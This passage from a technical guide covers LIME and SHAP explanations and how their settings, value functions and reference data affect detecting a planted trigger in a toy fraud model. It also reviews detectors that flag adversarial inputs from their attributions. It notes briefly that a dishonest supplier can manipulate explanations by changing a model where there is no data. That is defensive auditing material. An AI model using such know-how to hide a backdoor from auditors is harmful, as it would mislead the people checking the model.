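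Removing a feature has no obvious meaning in a table, since every payment, for example, must have an amount. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the public implementation handles this. It divides each numeric feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the reference data. For each variant, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value from that bin. A feature counts as present if the variant's value falls in the same bin as the original's. For categorical features, LIME draws values according to their frequency in the training data (Patel, 2026, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*). Unlike text and image variants, which are pieces of the original input, a tabular variant can therefore come from anywhere in the range of the data.

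LIME can expose a shortcut that accuracy figures don't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain the predictions of a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word worked much like a trigger, although nobody had planted it. A later section covers ContextCite, which applies a similar method to the text supplied to a language model.

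### LIME on a triggered payment

Suppose that a fraudulent payment with A, B and C has scored 0. Removing a feature means setting it to 0, which gives eight variants including the original. With only eight, the investigator can query them all and weight them equally instead of sampling. The best linear fit is

score = 0.40 + 0.45A − 0.25B − 0.25C

| A | B | C | Model's score | LIME's fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
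| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

This is a far clearer lead than the global surrogate gave. A gift message and a round amount should not lower a fraud score, and here each has a weight of −0.25. But the formula wrongly implies that a gift message lowers the score by 0.25 whether or not the amount is round, when in the model it has no effect unless the amount is also round. A linear formula with one weight per feature cannot express that both are needed.

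The formula is missing something, because it has an R-squared of only 0.72 and predicts 0.35 for a payment that scored 0. If the model did subtract 0.25 for each feature, LIME would give the same weights, but with an R-squared of 1. Adding a term for B and C together reduces their separate weights to zero, gives the pair a weight of −0.5, and raises R-squared to 0.85. The objective also allows trees as surrogates, and a tree with three levels would fit all eight scores exactly.

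Limiting the number of features can hide half the trigger. If the investigator asks for two features, LIME will keep A and either B or C, which are tied. A second run might keep the other.

Which payment is explained matters even more. For the 810 payments with neither B nor C, this version of LIME can remove at most A, so it gives the same explanation as it would for the clean model.

### Kernel width and the choice of variants

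The weights of −0.25 depend on treating all eight variants equally. The next table shows the triggered payment's explanation under other choices. In the first row, the variants have the same feature frequencies as the 1,000 payments, which is how tabular LIME treats categories. In the last two rows, each removed feature divides a variant's weight by 3 or by 9, as a narrower kernel would.

| Variants and their weighting | A | B | C | Fit for the triggered payment |
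|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequencies, equal weighting | +0.59 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| All eight, equal weighting | +0.45 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| All eight, divided by 3 per feature removed | +0.26 | −0.49 | −0.49 | 0.11 |
| All eight, divided by 9 per feature removed | +0.11 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.02 |

All four rows describe the same payment and the same model. The first row is the global linear surrogate again, because the variants are spread over the whole dataset and only 1% of them contain the trigger. The lower rows are closer to the model's behaviour near this payment, where removing B or C raises the score by 0.8 and removing A leaves it unchanged.

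The default settings for tabular data are close to those in the first row. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default kernel width as √(0.75d), where d is the number of features. With three features, a variant loses only a fifth of its weight for each feature that differs from the original. B and C would each get a coefficient below 0.1 in magnitude, and the fit would predict about 0.7 for a payment that scored 0. An investigator who looked only at the ranking of features would blame A, the one feature that plays no part in the suspicious result.

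Changing the width can also reverse or remove a feature's effect in the explanation. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) applied a simplified version of LIME to the model 10x₁ − 10x₂. With a width of 1, the two features had weights of about +11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. Their later paper found that this doesn't happen to linear models under the default weighting for tabular data, but the sign of a weight still changed with the width in a non-linear model trained on wine data.

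An investigator can detect this problem by repeating the explanation at several widths. No width is correct in general, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists the difficulty of tuning it, especially when there are many features, among LIME's weaknesses. For a single bad output, a narrow width seems more useful, provided that enough variants fall near the original.

### What the bins hide

Dividing numbers into bins causes errors that more sampling cannot remove. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that tabular LIME gives the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, to any two records that share a bin on every feature. Suppose a trigger is an amount between 499.00 and 499.99, and one bin runs from 400 to 600. A payment of 499.50 that scores 0 and an otherwise identical payment of 480 that scores 0.8 will get the same weights. Identical explanations for very different scores are therefore a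 warning sign.

Both explanations would also understate the trigger. Garreau and von Luxburg show that when a model changes its output only inside a rectangular region, LIME's weights are proportional to the share of the bins that the region fills, measured by how often LIME samples the region. A window one unit wide in a bin 200 wide would therefore barely affect the weights.

A region that fills more of its bins causes a different error. The weights can be large for a record that matches the region on one feature but is far from it on the others, even if the model is completely flat around that record. Garreau and von Luxburg regard this as an undesirable artefact, and it is a misleading explanation of the record. It could still be a lead for someone looking for a backdoor, because the large weights come from a real region elsewhere in the model.

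The number of bins also affects the weights. Garreau and von Luxburg took a linear model in ten dimensions, with data spread evenly between −10 and 10, and explained a record near the middle. Going from four bins to five brought every weight close to zero, because the record now fell in the central bin, whose average matched that of the other bins. An investigator can detect this by changing the number of bins or turning the binning off.

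### Noise between runs

Because LIME draws its variants at random, two runs on the same input and model can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because it weights variants by their closeness to the input. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traced the instability on images to that weighting. For an image with 20 superpixels and the default kernel width of 0.25, a variant with one superpixel removed has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one with half removed has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two variants in 100,000 have at most one superpixel removed, so a run with 16,384 variants will usually contain none.

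With almost no usable data, the penalty that keeps LIME's coefficients small dominates the fit. In Tan and colleagues' example, two runs of 16,384 variants produced explanations with an overlap below 0.4, where 1 means identical. They suggest drawing variants close to the original and weighting them equally, which leads to the same final answer with far fewer samples. At a kernel width of 0.25, their formula would leave nearly every variant identical to the original image, so widening the kernel as well seems wise.

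Later results show less variation between LIME runs. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 100 images, with the superpixels held fixed. Agreement between the rankings of the ten most important superpixels averaged 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. This figure can't be compared directly with the overlap reported by Tan and colleagues, who used a different measure on a single image.

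LIME's explanations of predictions on tabular data also vary between runs, though to a lesser degree. Zhou and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data 100 times, using 1,000 variants and requesting five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. Patel used 5,000 variants to explain an income model's predictions for 120 people. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, and the three most important features were usually the same. For SHAP, the subject of the next section, the correlation was 0.997.

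More variants reduce the noise, but someone has to decide how many are enough. Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, checks whether there are enough each time the lasso is about to add a feature. It compares the two leading candidates and estimates whether they would rank in the same order in a fresh sample. If that is too uncertain, it calculates how many variants would make the order reliable and starts again. The method needs an upper limit, because two equally important features, such as B and C in the fraud example, would keep it running indefinitely.

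Other proposals change how LIME selects variants. *Green LIME* (2025) replaces random sampling with the statistical design of experiments, partly to save queries, and notes that averaging over repeated runs is computationally demanding. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describes US-LIME, which concentrates on variants near both the input and the model's decision boundary. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys many such modifications and finds that gains in locality or stability often require more computing time.

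Investigators can measure the noise themselves, whichever version they use. They can follow the procedure in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which runs LIME several times, changing only the random samples, and averages the rank correlation over every pair of runs (45 pairs for ten runs).

Patel recommends using the variation between runs as a baseline before attributing a change in an explanation to anything else. In the income study, Patel grouped ages into bins in six different ways before passing them to an unchanged model. LIME's weight for age changed by more than the baseline in only two of the six. The same check applies when comparing a model before and after a suspicious update. If the weight of the gift message changes by 0.02 between versions and by 0.03 between two runs on the same version, the difference between versions is not evidence that the update had an effect.

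Agreement between runs shows only that LIME has sampled enough variants. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the weights converge to fixed values as the number of variants grows, but those values still depend on the kernel width and the bins. Ten runs at the default settings could all give A the largest weight in explaining the triggered payment, even if other settings would give a different result.

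### Correlated features

Tabular LIME samples each feature separately, so its variants ignore any correlation between features. Many of them are therefore inputs unlike the real data, which also affect partial dependence. The previous section's second example shows the effect on LIME, since x1 and x2 are always equal in the data but the model adds 10 only when x1 is high and x2 is low.

Suppose someone uses LIME to explain the record with both features at 0.9. There are four equal bins, the values are spread evenly inside them, and every variant counts equally. Being in the top bin of x1 gets a weight of 2.1, of which only 0.5 reflects the effect of x1 on real records. The other 1.6 comes from variants that combine a high x1 with a low x2. The same variants give x2 a weight of −0.53, although x2 has no effect on any real record.

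To check for this, the investigator can save the variants and count how many resemble anything in the reference data. Refitting the linear model on only those variants should leave a real effect roughly unchanged. If a weight disappears, it depended on combinations that never occur. As with the plots, the model's response to those combinations could come from a planted trigger or an accident of training.

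### When the local fit is poor

A linear formula may fit the model poorly even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested estimating the fit on the variants and showing it to the user. In Patel's study, the median R-squared was 0.545, and 20.3% of explanations fell below 0.5. Using LIME's own bins raised the median to about 0.62. R-squared was close to zero for Tan and colleagues' example image.

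The theoretical support for LIME is clearest for simple or smooth models. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that LIME's explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. For smooth image models, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that a superpixel's weight is similar to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. A backdoor that switches on abruptly is neither linear nor smooth. *Regional Explanations* reports that LIME struggles to identify the locally important features of a model that follows different rules in different regions, which is a fair description of the tampered fraud model.

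R-squared can also hide a large error on the original input, because it averages over the variants. In the first row of the kernel table, the fit has an R-squared of 0.968, yet its prediction for the triggered payment is off by 0.70. The investigator should always compare the surrogate's prediction for the original input with the model's actual score. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the two generally differ even when the model is linear, so a small gap means little, but a gap of 0.70 means that LIME hasn't explained the result.

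Either kind of poor fit can be a reason to look for parts of the input that act together. The investigator takes the features or words with the largest weights at several kernel widths and removes them from the original input, one at a time and in pairs. In the triggered payment, removing B and C together raises the score to 0.8, no more than removing either one alone does, so the trigger needs both. These scores come from the model itself, so the finding doesn't depend on the quality of any surrogate.

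## Dividing a prediction among features with SHAP

LIME's weight for the gift message on the triggered payment ranged from −0.05 to −0.67, depending on settings that the investigator has to choose with little guidance. SHAP, the best-known alternative, divides a prediction among the features in the only way that satisfies a list of properties a fair division should have. The investigator still has to decide what replaces a feature that is left out, and most disputes about SHAP are about that decision.

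### The Shapley value

The formula comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should share what they earn together. Let v(S) be the amount that the players in group S would earn on their own. What player i adds depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged over every possible order of joining. With M players, i's share is

φᵢ = sum, over all groups S without i, of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

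The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. Four properties single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody).
- Dummy: a player who never changes the total gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount get the same share.
- Linearity: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in each.

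Lundberg and Lee built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The players are the features of one input, v(S) is the model's average score when only the features in S keep their real values, and each φᵢ is an attribution. The players can also be larger units, such as the passages of text given to a language model, as a later section explains.

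Lundberg and Lee claimed that three properties uniquely determine the attributions. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency, and missingness gives zero to a feature that is absent from the input. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution must not fall. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that uniqueness also requires symmetry, because a method that always adds the features in one fixed order has all three properties but can give very different attributions.

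### The fraud example in full

The triggered payment has A, B and C all present and a score of 0. To find the value of keeping only A, the investigator sets A = 1 in all 1,000 payments and leaves B and C as they are. Ten payments then have the trigger and score 0, and the other 990 score 0.8, so the average is 0.792. The investigator finds the other values the same way.

| Features kept from the triggered payment | Average score |
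|---|---|
| None | 0.495 |
| A | 0.792 |
| B alone, or C alone | 0.45 |
| A with B, or A with C | 0.72 |
| B and C | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 |

Three features can join in six orders. Each row below shows how much the average score changes when each feature joins.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.297 | −0.072 | −0.720 |
| A, C, B | +0.297 | −0.720 | −0.072 |
| B, A, C | +0.270 | −0.045 | −0.720 |
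| B, C, A | 0 | −0.045 | −0.450 |
| C, A, B | +0.270 | −0.720 | −0.045 |
| C, B, A | 0 | −0.450 | −0.045 |
| Average | +0.189 | −0.342 | −0.342 |

The attributions add up to −0.495, the difference between this payment's score and the average. Whichever half of the trigger is added last gets most of the attribution, so a single fixed order would be misleading, and averaging over the orders treats B and C alike. A gift message and a round amount that each lower a fraud score by a third of a point deserve an investigation.

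An ordinary risky payment, with A but neither B nor C, gets +0.299 for A and +0.003 each for B and C. Lacking a gift message appears to raise the score slightly because a few of the reference payments have the trigger and this one doesn't, but 0.003 is too small to attract attention.

Analysts often summarise a whole model by averaging the absolute attributions over many records and drawing a bar for each feature. Over the 1,000 payments, the averages are 0.297 for A and 0.009 each for B and C, whereas the clean model's would be 0.3, 0 and 0. The backdoor is therefore hard to see in the global chart, although it is obvious in the explanation of a single triggered payment.

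The chart is better if it ranks features by their largest absolute attribution instead of their average. B and C then come first, at 0.342, ahead of A at 0.299. In a real model, many harmless features will have a large attribution on some record, so this ranking gives the investigator a list of records to read but doesn't establish that there was an attack. It also works only if the explained records include triggered payments. Without the ten here, the largest attribution for B or C is 0.038.

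### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP

With M features there are 2^M groups to evaluate, too many to try in most real models. The SHAP variants differ in how they avoid evaluating every group.

KernelSHAP is model-agnostic. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley values are also the solution to a weighted regression like LIME's, provided that each group S gets the weight

π(S) = (M − 1) / [(number of groups of the same size as S) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

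The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full one, which forces the fit to match the average score and the explained score exactly. Among the other groups, very small and very large ones have the most weight. With 15 features, a group of one has about 1,700 times the weight of a group of seven. KernelSHAP samples groups instead of trying them all, and for each sampled group it queries the model once per reference record. One explanation with 2,000 sampled groups and 100 reference records therefore takes 200,000 queries. The usual version assumes the absent features are independent of the ones kept.

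SHAP's attributions always add up to the model's score, so the match is no evidence that a sum describes the model well. SHAP therefore lacks a warning sign that LIME gave the investigator. LIME's formula predicted 0.35 for a payment that scored 0, and that gap was a reason to look for features acting together.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg published with two colleagues in 2018, handles decision trees and ensembles of them. It computes its values directly from the trees, without sampling. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth, so an ensemble of 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six takes roughly a million elementary steps. When a split depends on an absent feature, the original version follows both branches and weights them by the number of training records that took each one, as scikit-learn's fast method for partial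 dependence does, so poisoned training records may influence the average. Sundararajan and Najmi found the paper unclear about what this assumes, and Lundberg told them by email that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". Another version averages over records that the user supplies, and its running time grows with the number of records. Anyone checking a TreeSHAP result needs to know which version produced it.

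DeepSHAP, a method for neural networks, computes Shapley values for each small component, where they are easy to find, and combines them backwards through the network with a chain rule, as if each component were linear and the inputs independent. It needs roughly one forward and one backward pass for each reference record, but the result is an approximation that depends on how the network is built. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. Each feature should get 1/3. If the network multiplies the first two and then brings in the third, DeepSHAP gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the last two, the first feature gets the 1/2. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore get different explanations, so a change in DeepSHAP attributions after an update doesn't by itself show that the model's behaviour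 changed.

KernelSHAP only needs to query the model, while TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP need access to its internals. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, counted 24 algorithms for estimating Shapley value attributions. They distinguish how an algorithm estimates the values from how it removes a feature, and only the way it removes a feature changes what the attributions mean.

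### What replaces an absent feature

The rule for computing v(S) is called the value function. The worked example used the marginal, or interventional, value function, which takes the missing values from the reference records regardless of the values of the kept features. The conditional value function uses only reference records that match the explained input on the kept features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two give the same results when the features are independent, as they are in the fraud example.

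Suppose the records also contain a feature D, which marks orders from the shop's gift-card scheme and is present in exactly the ten payments with both B and C. The tampered model does not use D.

| Value function | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.189 | −0.342 | −0.342 | 0 |
| Conditional | +0.119 | −0.115 | −0.115 | −0.385 |

Keeping D = 1 under the conditional rule leaves only the ten triggered payments, whose average score is 0, so D appears to explain nearly all of the prediction. An investigator who trusted this explanation might delete D from the model's inputs and find that the backdoor still worked.

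Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal rule is correct in principle. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP conditionally and used the marginal average as an approximation that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues treat a model as a device whose inputs cause its output. To find out what an input does, one sets it by hand and leaves the others as they would have been, which breaks its statistical links to them. This requires no theory about how features cause one another in the world, because the question concerns only the model. Janzing and colleagues also warn that better estimates of the conditional average would make SHAP worse.

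Sundararajan and Najmi also found this problem with the conditional rule on real data. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the conditional rule gave non-zero attributions to the other seven as well. The rule also works badly with precise measurements. If every value in a record is unique, matching on any one feature leaves only the record itself, so all the features get equal attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this.

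Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) argue for the conditional rule in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They say marginal attributions can be wrong because they depend on how the model behaves on impossible inputs, and that they can hide a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive attribute. If a lender's model ignores sex but uses a feature that closely tracks it, the marginal rule gives sex an attribution of zero. Frye and colleagues say that zero hides the dependence, while Janzing and colleagues would call it correct. The two groups are answering different questions, since the conditional rule describes what a feature reveals about the score and the marginal rule describes how the model uses the feature.

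Someone who suspects tampering usually wants to know which features the model uses, so the marginal rule is the better default. Its off-data queries can even help reveal hidden behavior. In the earlier example, x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and the model adds 10 only when x1 is above 0.8 and x2 is below 0.2. For an ordinary record with both features at 0.9, the conditional rule gives each feature +0.2, which doesn't reveal the hidden region. The marginal rule gives +1.4 to x1 and −1.0 to x2, although the score is only 0.4 above average. Large attributions that nearly cancel are a reason to examine the mixed inputs behind them.

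The conditional explanation is still useful afterwards. In the gift-card example, D's large attribution would lead the investigator to the orders that carry the trigger, where they could start asking about innocent causes.

Other proposals fall between these rules. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) keeps the interventional definition but restricts queries to regions where data lie, which would also exclude a trigger planted outside those regions. According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), changing the model where there are no data can manipulate both marginal and conditional explanations, so neither rule is safe against a dishonest supplier. A later section discusses this problem.

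### How the reference data change the answer

A SHAP attribution always compares the input with reference data. The next table shows attributions for the same triggered payment, computed with the marginal rule and different reference data.

| Reference data | Average score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 payments | 0.495 | +0.189 | −0.342 | −0.342 |
| 990 payments, none with the trigger | 0.5 | +0.191 | −0.345 | −0.345 |
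| 900 payments, none with C | 0.5 | +0.195 | −0.315 | −0.380 |
| One payment with no features | 0.2 | +0.400 | −0.300 | −0.300 |
| One payment with A only | 0.8 | 0 | −0.400 | −0.400 |
| One payment with A and C | 0.8 | 0 | −0.800 | 0 |
| The ten triggered payments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the triggered payments from the reference data, or even every payment with C, hardly changes the SHAP result. Partial dependence for B went flat when all payments with C were removed, but SHAP takes B and C from the payment being explained. This makes SHAP much more robust to gaps in the reference data when the investigator already has a triggered input.

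The last row shows a more worrying case, in which the reference data come from the same suspicious batch as the payment. There is then no difference to explain and every attribution is zero, so having trusted reference records matters more than having many of them.

When SHAP uses a single reference record, the choice of record changes what is explained. Comparing with a payment that has only A shows why this risky payment scored lower than other risky ones, and gives the clearest result in the table. Comparing with a payment that already has C leaves half the trigger out of the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this flexibility as useful. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a reference record with the same age, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

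A baseline of all zeros is common but risky, because zero often has no particular meaning. Chen and colleagues show a linear model in which being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, even though the model and the person are the same.

Averaging over many reference records also loses information that the investigator could keep. The marginal attribution is the average of the attributions against each reference record separately, just as partial dependence is the average of individual curves. For the ordinary risky payment, B's +0.003 is the average of 990 zeros, five values of 0.2 and five of 0.4. The ten nonzero values all come from comparisons with triggered payments, so someone who listed the separate values could find the trigger while explaining an ordinary payment, as long as the reference data contained it. A random sample of 100 reference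 payments would miss all ten triggered payments about 35% of the time.

If the reference data contain no triggered payments, the ordinary payment's explanation is the same as the clean model's. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states the general principle that the attributions depend only on the model's output for the inputs the method builds from the explained record. Mixing the ordinary payment, which lacks B and C, with references that never have both cannot produce the trigger.

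### Features linked by protocol rules

In some fields, strict rules link the features. Network intrusion detection models, for example, classify traffic as harmless or malicious from measurements of each connection. Flags that exist only in the TCP protocol must be zero for other traffic, the largest packet can't be smaller than the average one, and a stored range must equal the maximum minus the minimum. If SHAP keeps the flags of a TCP connection but takes the protocol from a UDP reference record, it queries the model about traffic that cannot exist.

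In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) study explanation methods that follow such rules. They prove that if a method only makes queries that obey the rules, it gives the same explanation for any two models that answer all such queries identically, given the same random choices. The models must match in all the information the method takes from them, so if it uses gradients, those must match as well as the scores. They also prove that a single rule-breaking query can produce different explanations for models that agree on every input the rules allow.

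An investigator is less likely to miss a trigger with this kind of restriction than by staying near the data. An attacker who has to send real packets can send unusual ones but not impossible ones, so a trigger that breaks the rules is useless to them. Such a trigger could still matter if the attacker can write the feature records directly, or if the analyst's list of rules is wrong.

To apply the idea to KernelSHAP, El-Mahmoud and colleagues repair each mixed record before querying the model, for example by setting TCP flags to zero when the protocol is UDP. They note that a repair can alter several features at once and so defines a different game. Suppose a model's score is 1 if a certain TCP flag is set and 0 otherwise, and we explain a TCP record with the flag set against a UDP reference without it. Ordinary SHAP gives the flag the full credit of 1. With repair, keeping only the flag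 leaves the score at 0, because the repair removes the flag from a UDP record. The flag and the protocol then get 0.5 each, although the model doesn't use the protocol. Repair avoids impossible traffic, but it can credit features the model doesn't use, which is the fault Janzing and colleagues found in the conditional rule.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard SHAP with a rule-aware version on four public traffic datasets and three types of model. The rule-aware version takes its reference data from harmless traffic and, for KernelSHAP only, also repairs the mixed records. They measured how well the size of the attributions correlated with the drop in score when they replaced top-ranked features with average values. With the rule-aware version, the mean correlation barely changed for neural networks (0.63 to 0.62) and random forests (0.79 to 0.80), but rose for XGBoost, a tree ensemble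 (0.58 to 0.71). They don't report which SHAP variant each model used, so the XGBoost gain may have come from the reference data alone. Replacing features with averages can also break the protocol rules, which makes the measure doubtful.

The rule-aware version did worse than standard SHAP on other measures. After an evasion attack and repair, its attributions were less similar to the originals, averaging 0.123 against 0.221 for standard SHAP, where 1 means the same direction. Its mean time per explanation for XGBoost was about two seconds, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for standard SHAP. The audit didn't measure how often standard SHAP breaks the rules, so it isn't yet known how much of the difference comes from impossible queries. It does show that the choice of method can matter a lot. On one dataset, LIME and SHAP ranked the same neural network's features with a correlation of −0.137,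 slightly below the zero expected from unrelated rankings.

### What the theoretical objections prove

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that every value function has a serious drawback. The conditional rule gives credit to features the model doesn't use, and its attributions change when someone adds a redundant feature, as happened with feature D above. The marginal rule depends on querying the model with inputs unlike the data. Fixing either problem, they say, requires causal reasoning that complicates the method. They also doubt that people want an explanation to be a sum of separate contributions. Their examples and arguments show that Shapley's properties don't determine which value function to use, but not that the marginal rule fails at the narrower task for which Janzing and colleagues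 defend it, describing what a model does with its inputs.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that SHAP scores can mislead even when they are computed exactly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some set of features that guarantees the prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. In papers published since 2023, they have constructed classifiers in which irrelevant features get larger SHAP scores than relevant ones, or relevant features get zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the problem extends to regression models and that there are arbitrarily many models with misleading scores.

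The fraud example contains a mild case. B and C together guarantee a score of 0 whatever A is, so A is irrelevant to the triggered payment's score, yet SHAP gives it +0.189. An investigator could easily think this means A pushed the payment's score up, which it didn't. The value can be defended as correct by SHAP's definition, because SHAP averages A's effect over the joining orders, and A raises the expected score when it joins before the trigger is complete.

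These results show that the problem can arise, but not how often it does in models that people actually train. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) discourages using the current definition because of that uncertainty, and attributes the problem to the expected value inside v(S). Changing v(S) can remove the problem while keeping Shapley's formula. For example, v(S) can be 1 if the features in S guarantee the score and 0 if they don't. For the triggered payment, A then gets 0, and B and C, which make up the trigger, get 0.5 each. Such a guarantee is hard to prove for a large model because it has to hold for every possible value of the other features.

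In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result about attribution methods that are complete (their attributions add up as SHAP's do) and linear. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it easily is for neural networks, using their attributions to infer some facts about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether changing a feature would raise the score, can be no better than random guessing.

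A second fraud model shows how this can happen. Its score is 0.382 + 0.378A − 0.38B − 0.38C, ignoring that some scores fall below zero. It has the same average score as the tampered model and gives the triggered payment the same score of 0, with the same attributions of +0.189, −0.342 and −0.342. Removing the gift message from the payment raises the tampered model's score to 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5, but raises this model's score only to 0.38. Because the SHAP values are the same for both models, they can't show whether removing the message would raise the score above the threshold.

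Even the sign of a SHAP value can mislead, because removing a feature with a positive value can raise the prediction. Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP against human intuition with a sickness score of 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives each symptom +1, which was also the most common answer among the 30 people asked. But curing the fever and leaving the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5.

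The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attributions that have certain properties. Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once. The theorem is also a worst-case result for a class of models. If the investigator knew the model was additive, the attributions and the feature frequencies would be enough to recover the effect of each change.

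Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. For the triggered payment, this means checking how much B and C together change the score beyond their separate effects. This joint effect is v(B and C) − v(B) − v(C) + v(none). It equals −0.405, the same value as in the two-way ALE plot, and −0.648 when A is also kept. In the additive model, it is zero with or without A. SHAP has already narrowed the search to B and C, so the removal test from the section on LIME takes only a few queries.

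## Detecting adversarial inputs from their explanations

Anyone who read the SHAP values for the triggered payment could see that something was wrong, but nobody can check 100,000 explanations by hand. Since 2019, several research groups have trained a second model, called a detector, that uses the explanations to flag inputs someone may have altered.

### The hypothesis and the pipeline

The hypothesis is that a model's attributions for an adversarial example will look abnormal even when the input looks normal. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) offers a reason to expect this. It builds on earlier work that divides features into robust ones, such as a car's wheels, and non-robust ones, which are faint patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. A small alteration can affect only the non-robust features, so the model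 should rely on them more than usual when it classifies an altered image.

The hypothesis doesn't hold for every attack. Suppose a fraudster hides feature A from the clean fraud model. SHAP then attributes −0.3 to A and zero to B and C, as it does for the 500 genuine payments without A. No detector could tell the altered payment from those genuine ones, because they are identical. The hypothesis is more plausible for images, where an altered input almost never matches a genuine one exactly.

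Most of the detectors follow the same steps:

1. Explain a set of inputs known to be genuine.
2. Optionally, alter some inputs with known attack methods and explain those too.
3. Train the detector on the attributions. With examples of both kinds, it can be a supervised classifier that learns to tell them apart. With genuine examples only, it is an anomaly detector, which learns what normal explanations look like and scores how far a new one departs from them.
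4. Choose a threshold for the detector's score, using genuine inputs kept out of the training. The threshold determines the false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine inputs that the detector flags.
5. Test the detector on fresh genuine inputs and on attacks that played no part in its training.

If the "genuine" set in the first step contains attacks that nobody noticed, an anomaly detector will learn to treat their explanations as normal.

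### The first detectors

Fidel and colleagues used two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They computed SHAP values for the units in the model's penultimate layer because those units represent higher-level features than single pixels do. The CIFAR-10 model had 64 such units and ten classes, which gave 640 values per image. When an attack made the model label a car as a cat, the explanation combined parts of the usual patterns for cars and cats.

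The detector, a small neural network trained on explanations of both genuine and altered images, reached an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered input a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

In *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks*, Saito and Wang (2019) fed standard classifiers the SHAP values of the pixels in 10,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs. A random forest distinguished altered photographs from originals with 99.8% to 99.9% accuracy. All the altered photographs came from the Basic Iterative Method, a family of attacks that changes an image in many small steps.

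Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used a simpler kind of attribution called leave-one-out, which masks one pixel value at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. They noticed that these attributions are more spread out for altered images, and measured the spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This measure detects altered images near the model's decision boundary but fails when the model is confident in its wrong answer. They therefore also measured the spread for units in the middle layers, and combined all the measurements with a logistic regression. They tested the method with six attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

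Saito and Wang reported nearly the opposite pattern, with larger attributions for clean images than for altered ones. The two groups used different attribution methods, models and images, so both may be right. Together, their results suggest that altered inputs have no universal signature.

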